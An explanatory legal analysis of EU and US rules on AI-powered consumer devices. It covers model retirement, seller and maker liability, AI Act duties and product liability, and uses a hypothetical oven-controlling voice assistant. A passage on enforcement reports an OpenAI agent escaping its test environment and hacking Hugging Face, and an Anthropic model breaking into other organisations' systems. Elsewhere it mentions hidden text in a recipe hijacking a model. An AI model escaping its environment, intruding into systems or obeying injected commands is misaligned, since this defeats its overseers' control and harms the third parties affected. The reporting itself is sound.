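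EU countries may set liability periods longer than two years, and the directive allows for countries that set no fixed limit. Under an amendment that applies from 31 July 2026, a repair under these rules extends the shop's liability once by 12 months. If the shop had repaired a faulty microphone in 2029, its liability would run until 1 March 2031 and would apparently cover the oven too. A neighbour with the same speaker and a working microphone might have no remedy.

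### What the household can claim, and from whom

If the shop is liable, the household can first choose between repair and replacement, free of charge and within a reasonable time. Replacement wouldn't help, because every speaker of this type calls the same model. Repair would mean restoring oven control. The shop can't do that, but the maker could, either by switching to another provider's model or by writing ordinary software that recognises a few fixed oven commands. If the maker sent out such an update and the household didn't install it despite knowing the consequences, the shop would no longer be liable for the missing feature.

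The shop may refuse to repair or replace the speaker if both are impossible or would cost too much in the circumstances. The household can then ask for a price reduction or end the contract. The reduction matches the loss in value, so if losing oven control cuts the speaker's value from €200 to €150, the household gets €50 back. If the household ends the contract, it returns the speaker at the shop's expense and gets a refund, though national law may allow a deduction for 27 months of use. The household can't end the contract over a minor fault, but the shop has to prove that the fault is minor. The shop could prove this more easily for a speaker that mostly plays music than for one sold mainly for its oven control.

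All these claims are against the seller, which had no part in retiring the model. Being able to claim against the seller helps if the maker is abroad or bankrupt. Under the directive, the household has a claim against the maker only if the maker sold the household the speaker or gave a commercial guarantee of durability. A maker that gave such a guarantee must repair or replace the speaker for as long as the guarantee lasts.

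A shop that has paid can seek redress from a company earlier in the supply chain whose act or omission caused the fault, including a failure to provide updates. National law decides which company that is and on what conditions. *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation* concludes that the directive sets out the seller's duties to consumers in detail but not the seller's right of redress. A small shop may spend more than €200 trying to recover a €200 refund from a foreign maker. A claim against the model provider looks even weaker, because the provider dealt with the maker, not the shop, and probably reserved the right to retire its models.

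### When a company may change a service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the Digital Content Directive, covers digital services that consumers buy separately, such as a chatbot app. It excludes a service that comes with a product under the sales contract. But if a household later pays the maker of its speaker €60 a year for a cooking service that plans meals and runs the oven, the directive governs that contract, and the household's claim is against the maker.

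The service must stay in conformity for the whole contract. The maker may still change it beyond what conformity requires if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the maker explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the maker must also give reasonable notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. A household that paid €60 for a year's service on 1 January 2030, lost oven control on 1 June and ended the contract at the end of that month would get about €30 back within 14 days, but it could not insist that the maker restore oven control.

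The maker can avoid this exit right by letting customers keep the old version at no extra cost, as long as that version still conforms. This option no longer works once the provider has shut down the old model.

The Sale of Goods Directive has no matching rule letting a seller change a service included with the product. A maker that expects its models to change therefore has a reason to sell a cheap speaker with basic functions and offer the AI features as a subscription. Buyers would at least see that those features have their own price and contract.

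### Two devices that stopped working

Embodied, a Californian company, sold a $799 talking robot called Moxie to families with children aged five to ten. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, Google's service turned the child's speech into text, and part of that text could go to OpenAI if Embodied's own language software had no answer. In December 2024, Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports, the lead investor pulled out of a funding round, and Embodied announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop within days. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that nobody would be left to pay for the robot's cloud AI, although neither Google nor OpenAI had withdrawn its service.

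Embodied gave refunds only to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, Latin Times reported. It later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot from a computer at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update before its servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. It offered no customer support or warranty and pointed owners to a Reddit forum. The setup instructions include opening an OpenAI account, so the robot still depends on another company's model, now through the family's own account. Customers might not have expected this much from a company with no money, but many parents would find the installation difficult.

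The AI Pin, a small wearable assistant from the start-up Humane, cost $699 at launch and $499 from October 2024, plus $24 a month, according to SlashGear's *Humane Is Killing Its Disastrous AI Pin*. In February 2025 Humane announced a deal with the computer maker HP and gave owners about ten days' notice that the pins would stop connecting to its servers. Nolan (2025) reported that Humane would delete all remaining customer data at the same time. Calls, messages and AI answers ended on 28 February, according to Android Authority. Only offline information such as the battery level remained available, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025).

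Humane refunded only pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, and only if the owner asked by 27 February. Someone who had paid the launch price and ten months of subscription, $939 in total, got no refund for the device. HP bought Humane's assets, not the company. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argues that this gives HP a stronger legal case for avoiding responsibility for existing owners. It also points out that a connected product needs continued spending on servers and security, which a buyer of assets can decline to take on.

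Under the EU rules, a family that bought either device from a shop would have had a claim for at least two years, long enough to cover every AI Pin sold. The shop could not have repaired or replaced the device, so it would have owed a refund. But the claim's value depends on whether the seller can pay. A family that had bought directly from Embodied would have been one of many creditors of a company that had run out of money.

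### Telling buyers when support will end

Some laws and bills concentrate on warning buyers in advance. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires makers of connected products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The information must be clear to someone without technical knowledge, according to a law firm's summary quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 898* (2026). The period must also appear on the maker's website if the site invites people to buy the product. Unlike the EU, which has a five-year floor for security support, the UK sets no minimum length. Its rule also covers only security updates, so a British buyer of the voice assistant would learn how long the speaker will receive them, but not how long it will operate the oven.

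In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on more general rules. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), its staff tested whether buyers can find out how long a connected product's software will be supported. In September and October 2024, they picked 184 products in 64 categories, using lists of recommended products and a general web search. For each one, they spent up to three minutes searching the manufacturer's product page and up to three searching Google.

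Of the 184 product pages, 163 (88.6%) gave no support period or end date. Staff found nothing through Google for 124 products (67.4%), and neither the product page nor Google gave an answer for 120 (65%). In 30 cases, Google led staff to information elsewhere on the manufacturer's site that was missing from the product page. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturers' support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

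The sample wasn't random. Staff also did not open linked manuals or warranties, so some of the missing dates may be in those documents, where few buyers look. The survey measured what companies disclose, not how long they support their products. It is still strong evidence that people cannot compare support periods when they shop.

The FTC staff suggest three legal grounds for action. A company may deceive buyers if it states or implies how long a product will work without disclosing how long it will provide the necessary updates. Failing to provide updates, or to disclose how long they will last, may be unfair if it causes substantial harm that buyers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. For products with a written warranty, silence about updates may breach the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, which requires clear warranty terms before the sale of products costing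 more than $15. These are the staff's views, not binding rules, and a household can't sue under the FTC Act itself. If the voice assistant's American packaging showed an oven and gave no dates, the FTC would have to show that the picture implied a promise about how long oven control would last.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and three other groups wrote a model bill to fill this gap. Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) would make manufacturers disclose how long they will provide the technical support, security updates and bug fixes a product needs to function securely. In 2026 legislators in at least three states took up similar bills, with little success. The New York bill reached the Senate but stayed in its Rules Committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10132B* (2026). On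 4 June, its last session day of the year, the Senate instead passed a bill requiring repairability scores on electronics, according to Lane's *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor* (2026). In Massachusetts, a Senate bill went to the Ways and Means Committee on 22 July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026). On 24 August the House version went into a study order, which usually ends a bill's progress, and FastDemocracy's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) lists no later action.

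California's SB 898 went furthest towards requiring products to keep working. The state Senate passed it 30 to 8 with a five-year minimum support period. After industry groups objected, an Assembly committee replaced the minimum with a period that matches consumers' reasonable expectations, based on the product's nature, price, advertising and competitors. Support would have included the updates a buyer needs for "ordinary use" of the product as advertised, so it would probably have covered the voice assistant's oven control.

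The amended text, in GovBuddy's *SB 898* (2026), also let a manufacturer shorten a promised support period if unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control made support unfeasible. One example was the loss of a third party's programming interface that the manufacturer could not reasonably replace. An ordinary model retirement would be a weak justification under this wording, because providers often retire models and usually name a successor. A sudden government order like the one against Claude Fable 5 might qualify if no other model could do the job.

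The bill would also have required makers to notify owners six months before support ended. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that manufacturers may not know that far ahead when support will end. The objection has some merit for a maker whose model provider gives only 60 days' notice. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

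## What the EU AI Act asks of model providers and product makers

The AI Act places substantial obligations on companies that offer their models only as an online service, while EU consumer law and the Cyber Resilience Act require little of them. Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

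The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and distinguishes it from an "AI system", the finished thing that people use, such as the voice assistant. The strictest duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

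| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

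The original dates for the last two rows were August 2026 and August 2027.

### What a model provider must tell product makers

Article 53 requires a model provider to write and keep up to date documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with the 2026 changes, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may withhold trade secrets. The duty doesn't depend on how risky the product is, so the voice assistant's maker benefits too.

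*Annex XII*, in the copy published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets the minimum contents of the documentation, starting with a general description of the model. The provider must also describe the tasks it intends the model for, the uses it forbids, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list includes the release date but not the expected retirement date or error rates. A maker that wants to know how often the model confuses "on" with "off" has to rely on the provider's broader duty to explain the model's limitations.

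The duty to keep the documentation current should help when somebody finds a new flaw. If the provider learns in 2029 that text hidden in a recipe can take control of the model, it probably has to add this to the documentation. But Article 53 only requires it to make the documentation available, not to send anyone a warning, so a product maker that last looked in 2028 could miss the change.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, with more precise commitments. A provider that signs it promises to publish contact details for product makers and to answer their requests for necessary further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. It also promises to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model. An expert investigating a kitchen fire in 2034 could therefore find out how the provider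 had described a model it retired in 2029. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 53, while other providers must show it in another adequate way. But the code has limited legal force. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act, and according to its recitals, codes create no presumption that a signatory complies. A signatory that takes 30 days to answer the voice assistant's maker has broken a promise, and the Commission could treat the delay as evidence of a breach of the Act, but the delay isn't automatically a breach.

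Article 53 exempts providers of open models from the documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption makes some sense, because a product maker that has the weights can run its own tests for as long as it likes. But it can't learn from the weights what the developer learned from testing, and a small speaker company may not be able to repeat that work.

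The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A maker that downloads a very large open model therefore has a stronger right to documentation than one that downloads a small model, although the small model is more likely to run on a speaker's hardware.

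### Who becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, credit scoring, emotion recognition and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. When several companies have worked on one system, Article 25 determines which of them is the provider.

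Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, a staffing agency that puts its own name on the program becomes the provider, although the two companies may divide the work differently by contract. A consultancy also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the first provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying model could qualify, unless the first provider had planned for it. A company that uses an ordinary office chatbot, which is not high-risk, to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose.

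In each case the first company stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 regulation made this duty more specific. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the first company must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

The original provider can avoid its duties to help the new provider if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For the seller of an office chatbot, a sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so the new provider could be left without help when it probably needs help most. A company whose system was high-risk from the start cannot use this opt-out.

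A company that supplies only a model is not the first provider of a system, so it falls under Article 25(4) instead. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 version expressly covers suppliers of AI models. It exempts companies that publish free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means the publisher of an open general-purpose model needs a written agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk system, including companies it does not know of. In practice the licence would probably have to serve as the agreement, though a standard licence seldom promises any help.

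Breaches of these two duties now carry fines, under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small companies and, since July 2026, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A small company with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million, and a model provider with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

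A company that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 help companies work out whether they count as a model's provider. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If it can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

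Few product makers will come near this threshold. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text processed, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. If the voice assistant's maker fine-tuned that model on 5,000 household commands of 200 tokens each, three times over, it would process 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners and integrators as separate groups in the supply chain. The voice assistant's maker would belong to both, but the guidelines would not change its duties.

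Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. A company could use very little of it to strip the safeguards from an open model such as Zhipu's and publish the result. It would stay far below the threshold, so Article 53 would not oblige it to tell product makers what it had changed.

### Whether the voice assistant is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list or because it is a safety component of a product. The voice assistant's uses are not on the list. The list includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of heating, but a control for one home's radiators is not infrastructure. However, if a new feature judged from people's voices whether they were angry, the speaker would become an emotion recognition system, and the high-risk duties would apply from the first sale in January 2028.

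The safety-component route has two conditions, and the first is that the AI is a safety component. Since the 2026 regulation, AI that serves only convenience or automation does not count, which seems to describe a voice assistant. But the regulation makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and this probably covers a model that can light an oven in an empty house. If someone must also press a button on the oven, the maker has a good argument that the exception doesn't apply.

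The second condition is that an EU safety law named in the Act covers the product and provides for an independent body to assess it. A Wi-Fi speaker is radio equipment, which one of those laws covers. The maker might need an independent assessment of how the speaker uses radio frequencies, but under the amendment, assessments that concern only risks other than health and safety don't count. The Cyber Resilience Act may also require an independent assessment, but it isn't one of the named laws. The voice assistant therefore doesn't meet the second condition and is very likely not high-risk.

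A gas oven with the same model built in would probably be high-risk, because EU law requires an independent body to examine gas appliances. Electric ovens generally need no such examination. The classification therefore depends partly on how the oven is heated, even though a misheard command could start a fire in either kind. Nobody has tested the new wording, because these duties don't apply until August 2028.

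If an authority did decide that the speaker was a high-risk product, the speaker would still be exempt at first, because the maker sells the first unit in January 2028, seven months before the duties for such products begin. Under recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, the date of the first unit applies to every unit of the same type and model, so identical speakers sold in 2030 would also be exempt. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, each unit counts separately. The exemption ends when the maker significantly changes the design, and replacing the AI model might be such a change. If the provider retires a snapshot in 2029 and the maker has to replace it, the speaker could then come under the full high-risk rules.

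### Corrective action, incident reports and complaints

If the maker of the gas oven had reason to think its product no longer met the Act's requirements, Article 20 would require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product at once, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and businesses that use the product. If the product endangered people, the maker would also have to tell the authorities. The maker can't repair an online model, so it would probably disable voice control until it had a replacement or a reliable check.

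Article 73 requires makers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property. A maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

None of this applies to the voice assistant if it isn't high-risk. Other EU product safety laws still require its maker to correct or recall a dangerous speaker. After a recall, the maker must normally offer households at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and a refund. Under the AI Act, the maker's main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

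Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, and where appropriate to national authorities. These providers' special duties concern large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission notice. Signatories of the code of practice accept reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, with ten days for a death. They also agree to make it easy for product makers to report incidents to them.

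Neither the article nor the code requires a provider to share incident reports with companies that build on its model. Suppose a kitchen fire kills someone, and the provider concludes that its model probably misread a command given to a speaker. The provider would report to the AI Office within ten days, but the makers of other speakers that use the same model might not find out unless the provider told them or updated its documentation.

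A product maker that thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the Commission. Article 89 requires a reasoned complaint that names the provider's contact point (Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the maker must explain why it qualifies and email a signed form, in any official EU language, to the AI Office. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones, which may put off a small company that depends on the provider it is complaining about. The published procedure sets no deadline for a decision and offers the maker no payment or other remedy. It covers only Articles 53 to 55, so a maker could complain about missing documentation but not about a contract or a model's retirement date.

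### The Commission's power to remove a model

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* allows it, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding instead of taking further action.

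A provider that fails to comply with the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2026 the European Union published procedural rules for opening and closing cases that may lead to such fines.

If the Commission had a model withdrawn, the voice assistant would stop answering, much as products built on Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Article 93 gives product makers no right to a hearing or a transition period. They could argue that cutting off heating controls overnight is not "appropriate", and the Commission might well listen, but the text leaves that to its judgement. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

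The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The first reported step was to send unnamed developers information requests on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organisations' systems.

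Constantin (2026), citing the Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office wanted more and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation of models and how companies monitor how their models are used. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

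The Commission may open formal proceedings next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that these could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So "investigation" is accurate only in a loose sense, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faces a formal charge.

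The legal basis is also in dispute. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case would probably be stronger if the models involved were already on the market.

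The case matters to product makers mainly because it will show how quickly the Commission acts and how severe a measure it is willing to choose. None of the topics made public concerns the documentation that providers must give product makers.

### Whether a provider must keep a model available

No article of the AI Act requires a provider to keep a model available, announce its retirement or compensate product makers for losing it. Article 53 deals with describing a model, and a provider that complies can still shut the model down the next month. Under Article 25, the first provider of a system owes information and access for testing, but not continued supply. Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to have a model withdrawn, but not to order a provider to keep one running. Fines go to public budgets, so any compensation for a maker that loses its model has to come from a contract or liability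 law.

The best argument for an implied duty rests on the written agreement in Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system must keep it accurate and safe for as long as people use it, so it needs to know when the underlying model will change or be withdrawn. Notice of retirement could therefore count as "necessary information" under that article. This reading seems reasonable, and a supplier that refused to discuss notice would risk a fine. The argument for a duty to keep supplying the model is much weaker, because a product no longer breaches any accuracy requirement once its maker has switched it off.

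The gas oven's maker could use this argument in negotiations, but the voice assistant's maker could not, because its product isn't high-risk. It depends on the notice promised in the provider's own policy. Suppose the provider announces on 2 April 2030 that it will retire the model on 1 June, and the maker asks the same day how the recommended successor handles commands that contain "don't". If the provider has signed the code of practice, the answer should arrive by 16 April, which leaves 46 days to test the new model and move every home to it. If the answer is late or useless, the maker can complain to the Commission, but the provider will still shut down the old model on 1 June.

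## Who pays for harm under the new EU product liability rules

The AI Act does not compensate a household whose kitchen burns, so the household has to claim from a company. It would mainly use the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its strict liability.

The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from the original "after 9 December", which left products first supplied on that day outside both the old and new rules. A speaker that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it starts a fire in 2032, while the voice assistant, on sale from January 2028, comes under the new ones.

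### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive works through national laws, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by the summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and the firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

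Germany's parliament passed its implementing act on 8 October, but Austria is running late. The Austrian justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, advises other small software makers to prepare as if the law already applied.

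The delay matters because a victim can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. An Austrian court would have to apply the country's 1988 act, interpreting it in line with the new directive as far as the wording allows, and the victim might have to claim any shortfall from the state. Austria will probably have its law before the voice assistant goes on sale in 2028, but this isn't guaranteed. France adopted the 1985 directive in 1998, ten years after the deadline.

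### An online model as a component

Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old rules, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists it as one. According to the recitals, this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. A digital service also counts as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it. One example in the recitals is a voice-assistant service that lets people control other products by speaking.

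The directive does not mention foundation models. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but under the AI Act that provider is the speaker's maker. A model provider could therefore argue that its model is only a file of numbers and so counts as information, which the directive excludes. This argument seems weak when the provider runs the model itself. The directive covers software because software can cause damage when it runs, and this model runs every time someone talks to the speaker. The argument is a little stronger for weights that anyone can download.

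Liability then depends largely on whether a component is within the product maker's "control", which the directive defines broadly. A maker controls a component if it connects the component to the product, or consents to another company connecting or supplying it. The voice assistant's maker chose the model and sells the speaker as one that understands speech, so the model is within its control, even though the maker can't inspect or correct it. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a change the provider makes to its own service is not a modification by the maker, but under the liability directive the maker pays for the harm that the change causes.

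The oven's manufacturer has not consented to the speaker merely by offering an interface that smart speakers can use. It could still be liable for the oven, because a court must consider how other devices can be expected to affect it. An oven that any device on the home network can heat to 250 degrees with nobody nearby may itself be defective.

### What the household can recover

Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a property company whose building burns has to rely on its contract or national negligence law. An insurer that has paid for the damage can take over the injured person's claim, so the speaker's maker would often face an insurance company with its own fire investigators.

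Suppose the voice assistant starts an oven fire one evening in March 2031.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, including the oven | €29,000 | Yes |
| Treatment and lost pay for a burnt hand | €3,000 | Yes |
| Hotel during the repairs | €2,000 | Yes, because it results from the property damage |
| Recovering family photos from a damaged laptop | €1,000 | Yes, unless a free backup exists |
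| Smoke damage in the flat next door | €5,000 | Yes, by the neighbour |
| The speaker | €200 | No |
| A camera used only for work | €1,500 | No |

The recoverable losses come to €40,000. Compensation for pain from the burn depends on national law. The new directive drops the 1985 rule that claimants bear the first €500 of property damage. It also prevents national law from capping the total.

The table includes the oven because the household bought it separately. If the same model came built into a gas oven, the directive would not cover the oven itself, because it excludes damage to a product from a defective component that the product's manufacturer installed. The household would have to claim for the oven under sales law and for the rest of the kitchen under the directive.

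Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters more for a talking toy or a chatbot than for an oven. The directive does not cover privacy breaches, discrimination or pure financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Claimants must use other law to recover excluded losses, and often have to prove fault. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

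A household therefore has no claim under the directive merely because the provider withdrew a model and the speaker stopped working. The directive does not cover damage to the allegedly defective product itself, which here is the speaker. It also does not cover purely financial loss, and the lost convenience is at most that.

The situation is different if losing the model damages something else. If the heating stays off during a week of frost and the pipes burst, the household has lost property, and the question becomes whether the speaker was defective. Under the recitals, a product that relies on the internet can be defective if it fails to stay safe when the connection drops. The same reasoning should apply when the connection works but the model is no longer available. If the speaker let the radiators go cold instead of keeping a minimum temperature, a household away on holiday would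 have a strong case against the maker. The case would be weaker if someone had been at home and could have turned the heating on by hand.

### Proving that the speaker was defective

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and how people can be expected to use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as by children or people who aren't paying attention. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a line in the manual saying "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the maker. The box shows the speaker turning an oven off, so a buyer can reasonably expect that it won't turn the oven on instead.

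The directive sets no acceptable error rate. A maker might argue that everybody knows language models sometimes fail, so nobody can expect fewer than one misheard command in 10,000. That argument could succeed if the result is a bad playlist, but it would probably fail for an oven, because ordinary software can check the command before the oven heats up.

Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The recitals state that a manufacturer which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The voice assistant uses a fixed snapshot and doesn't learn, but these provisions would cover a speaker that adapted to each family's habits. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements too, so a speaker that obeys oven commands hidden in a recipe website can be defective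 even though a criminal wrote them. If the oven starts a fire, the criminal's part in it does not reduce what the maker owes the household.

The release of a better model is not enough to prove that the old one was defective. A recall is not enough either, though a court must take it into account. If the provider withdraws the snapshot as unsafe a month after the fire, the household can use the withdrawal as evidence but still has to prove its claim.

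Harm from a product's advice is harder to fit under the directive than harm from its actions. If the assistant recommends too low a temperature for chicken and the family falls ill, the maker could argue that the harm came from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A court could treat the speaker differently because its software composed the advice, whereas the newspaper only carried it, but no court has decided this under the new directive.

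### Evidence, and what courts will presume

The household can't inspect the model, so Article 9 allows it to ask the court for the defendant's evidence. It must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. A fire report showing that the fire started at the oven and an app history showing a spoken command a minute earlier would probably be enough. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also order the company to present complicated material in an understandable form. For a language model, that might mean a readable list of the oven commands it received that evening and what it did with each.

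This right applies only once a case is in court, and by then the provider may have deleted its records, which it often keeps for no more than 30 days. It also applies only against defendants, so a household that sues only the speaker's maker has to use national procedural law to get the provider's records, if that law allows it. A careful lawyer would write to both companies within days of the fire and ask them to preserve everything.

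The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during normal use or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. If attackers start the fire through a security hole that the maker should have closed under the Cyber Resilience Act, that breach helps the household's claim. A missing security patch does not help if the model misheard "off", because the patch would not have prevented the fire.

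Once a product is shown to be defective, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If proof is excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant has to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

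The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, the oven's maker might produce a log showing that the family asked for 250 degrees and went out. The maker therefore has good reason to keep its own records of oven commands, in addition to the provider's.

Claimants may qualify for help with proof more easily in some countries than in others. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith. The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so a court may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is allowed.

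### Whom the household can sue

The speaker's maker is liable for the whole product, including defects in any component within its control. A company that only puts its name on a speaker someone else made is also liable as a manufacturer.

The model provider is liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the speaker defective. This is harder to prove, because the household has to show what safety people can expect from a general-purpose model. The provider would argue that it sold a model for answering text, and that a model with a small error rate is usable in a product with proper checks. That argument would be less convincing if the provider had known for months that one snapshot reversed simple commands.

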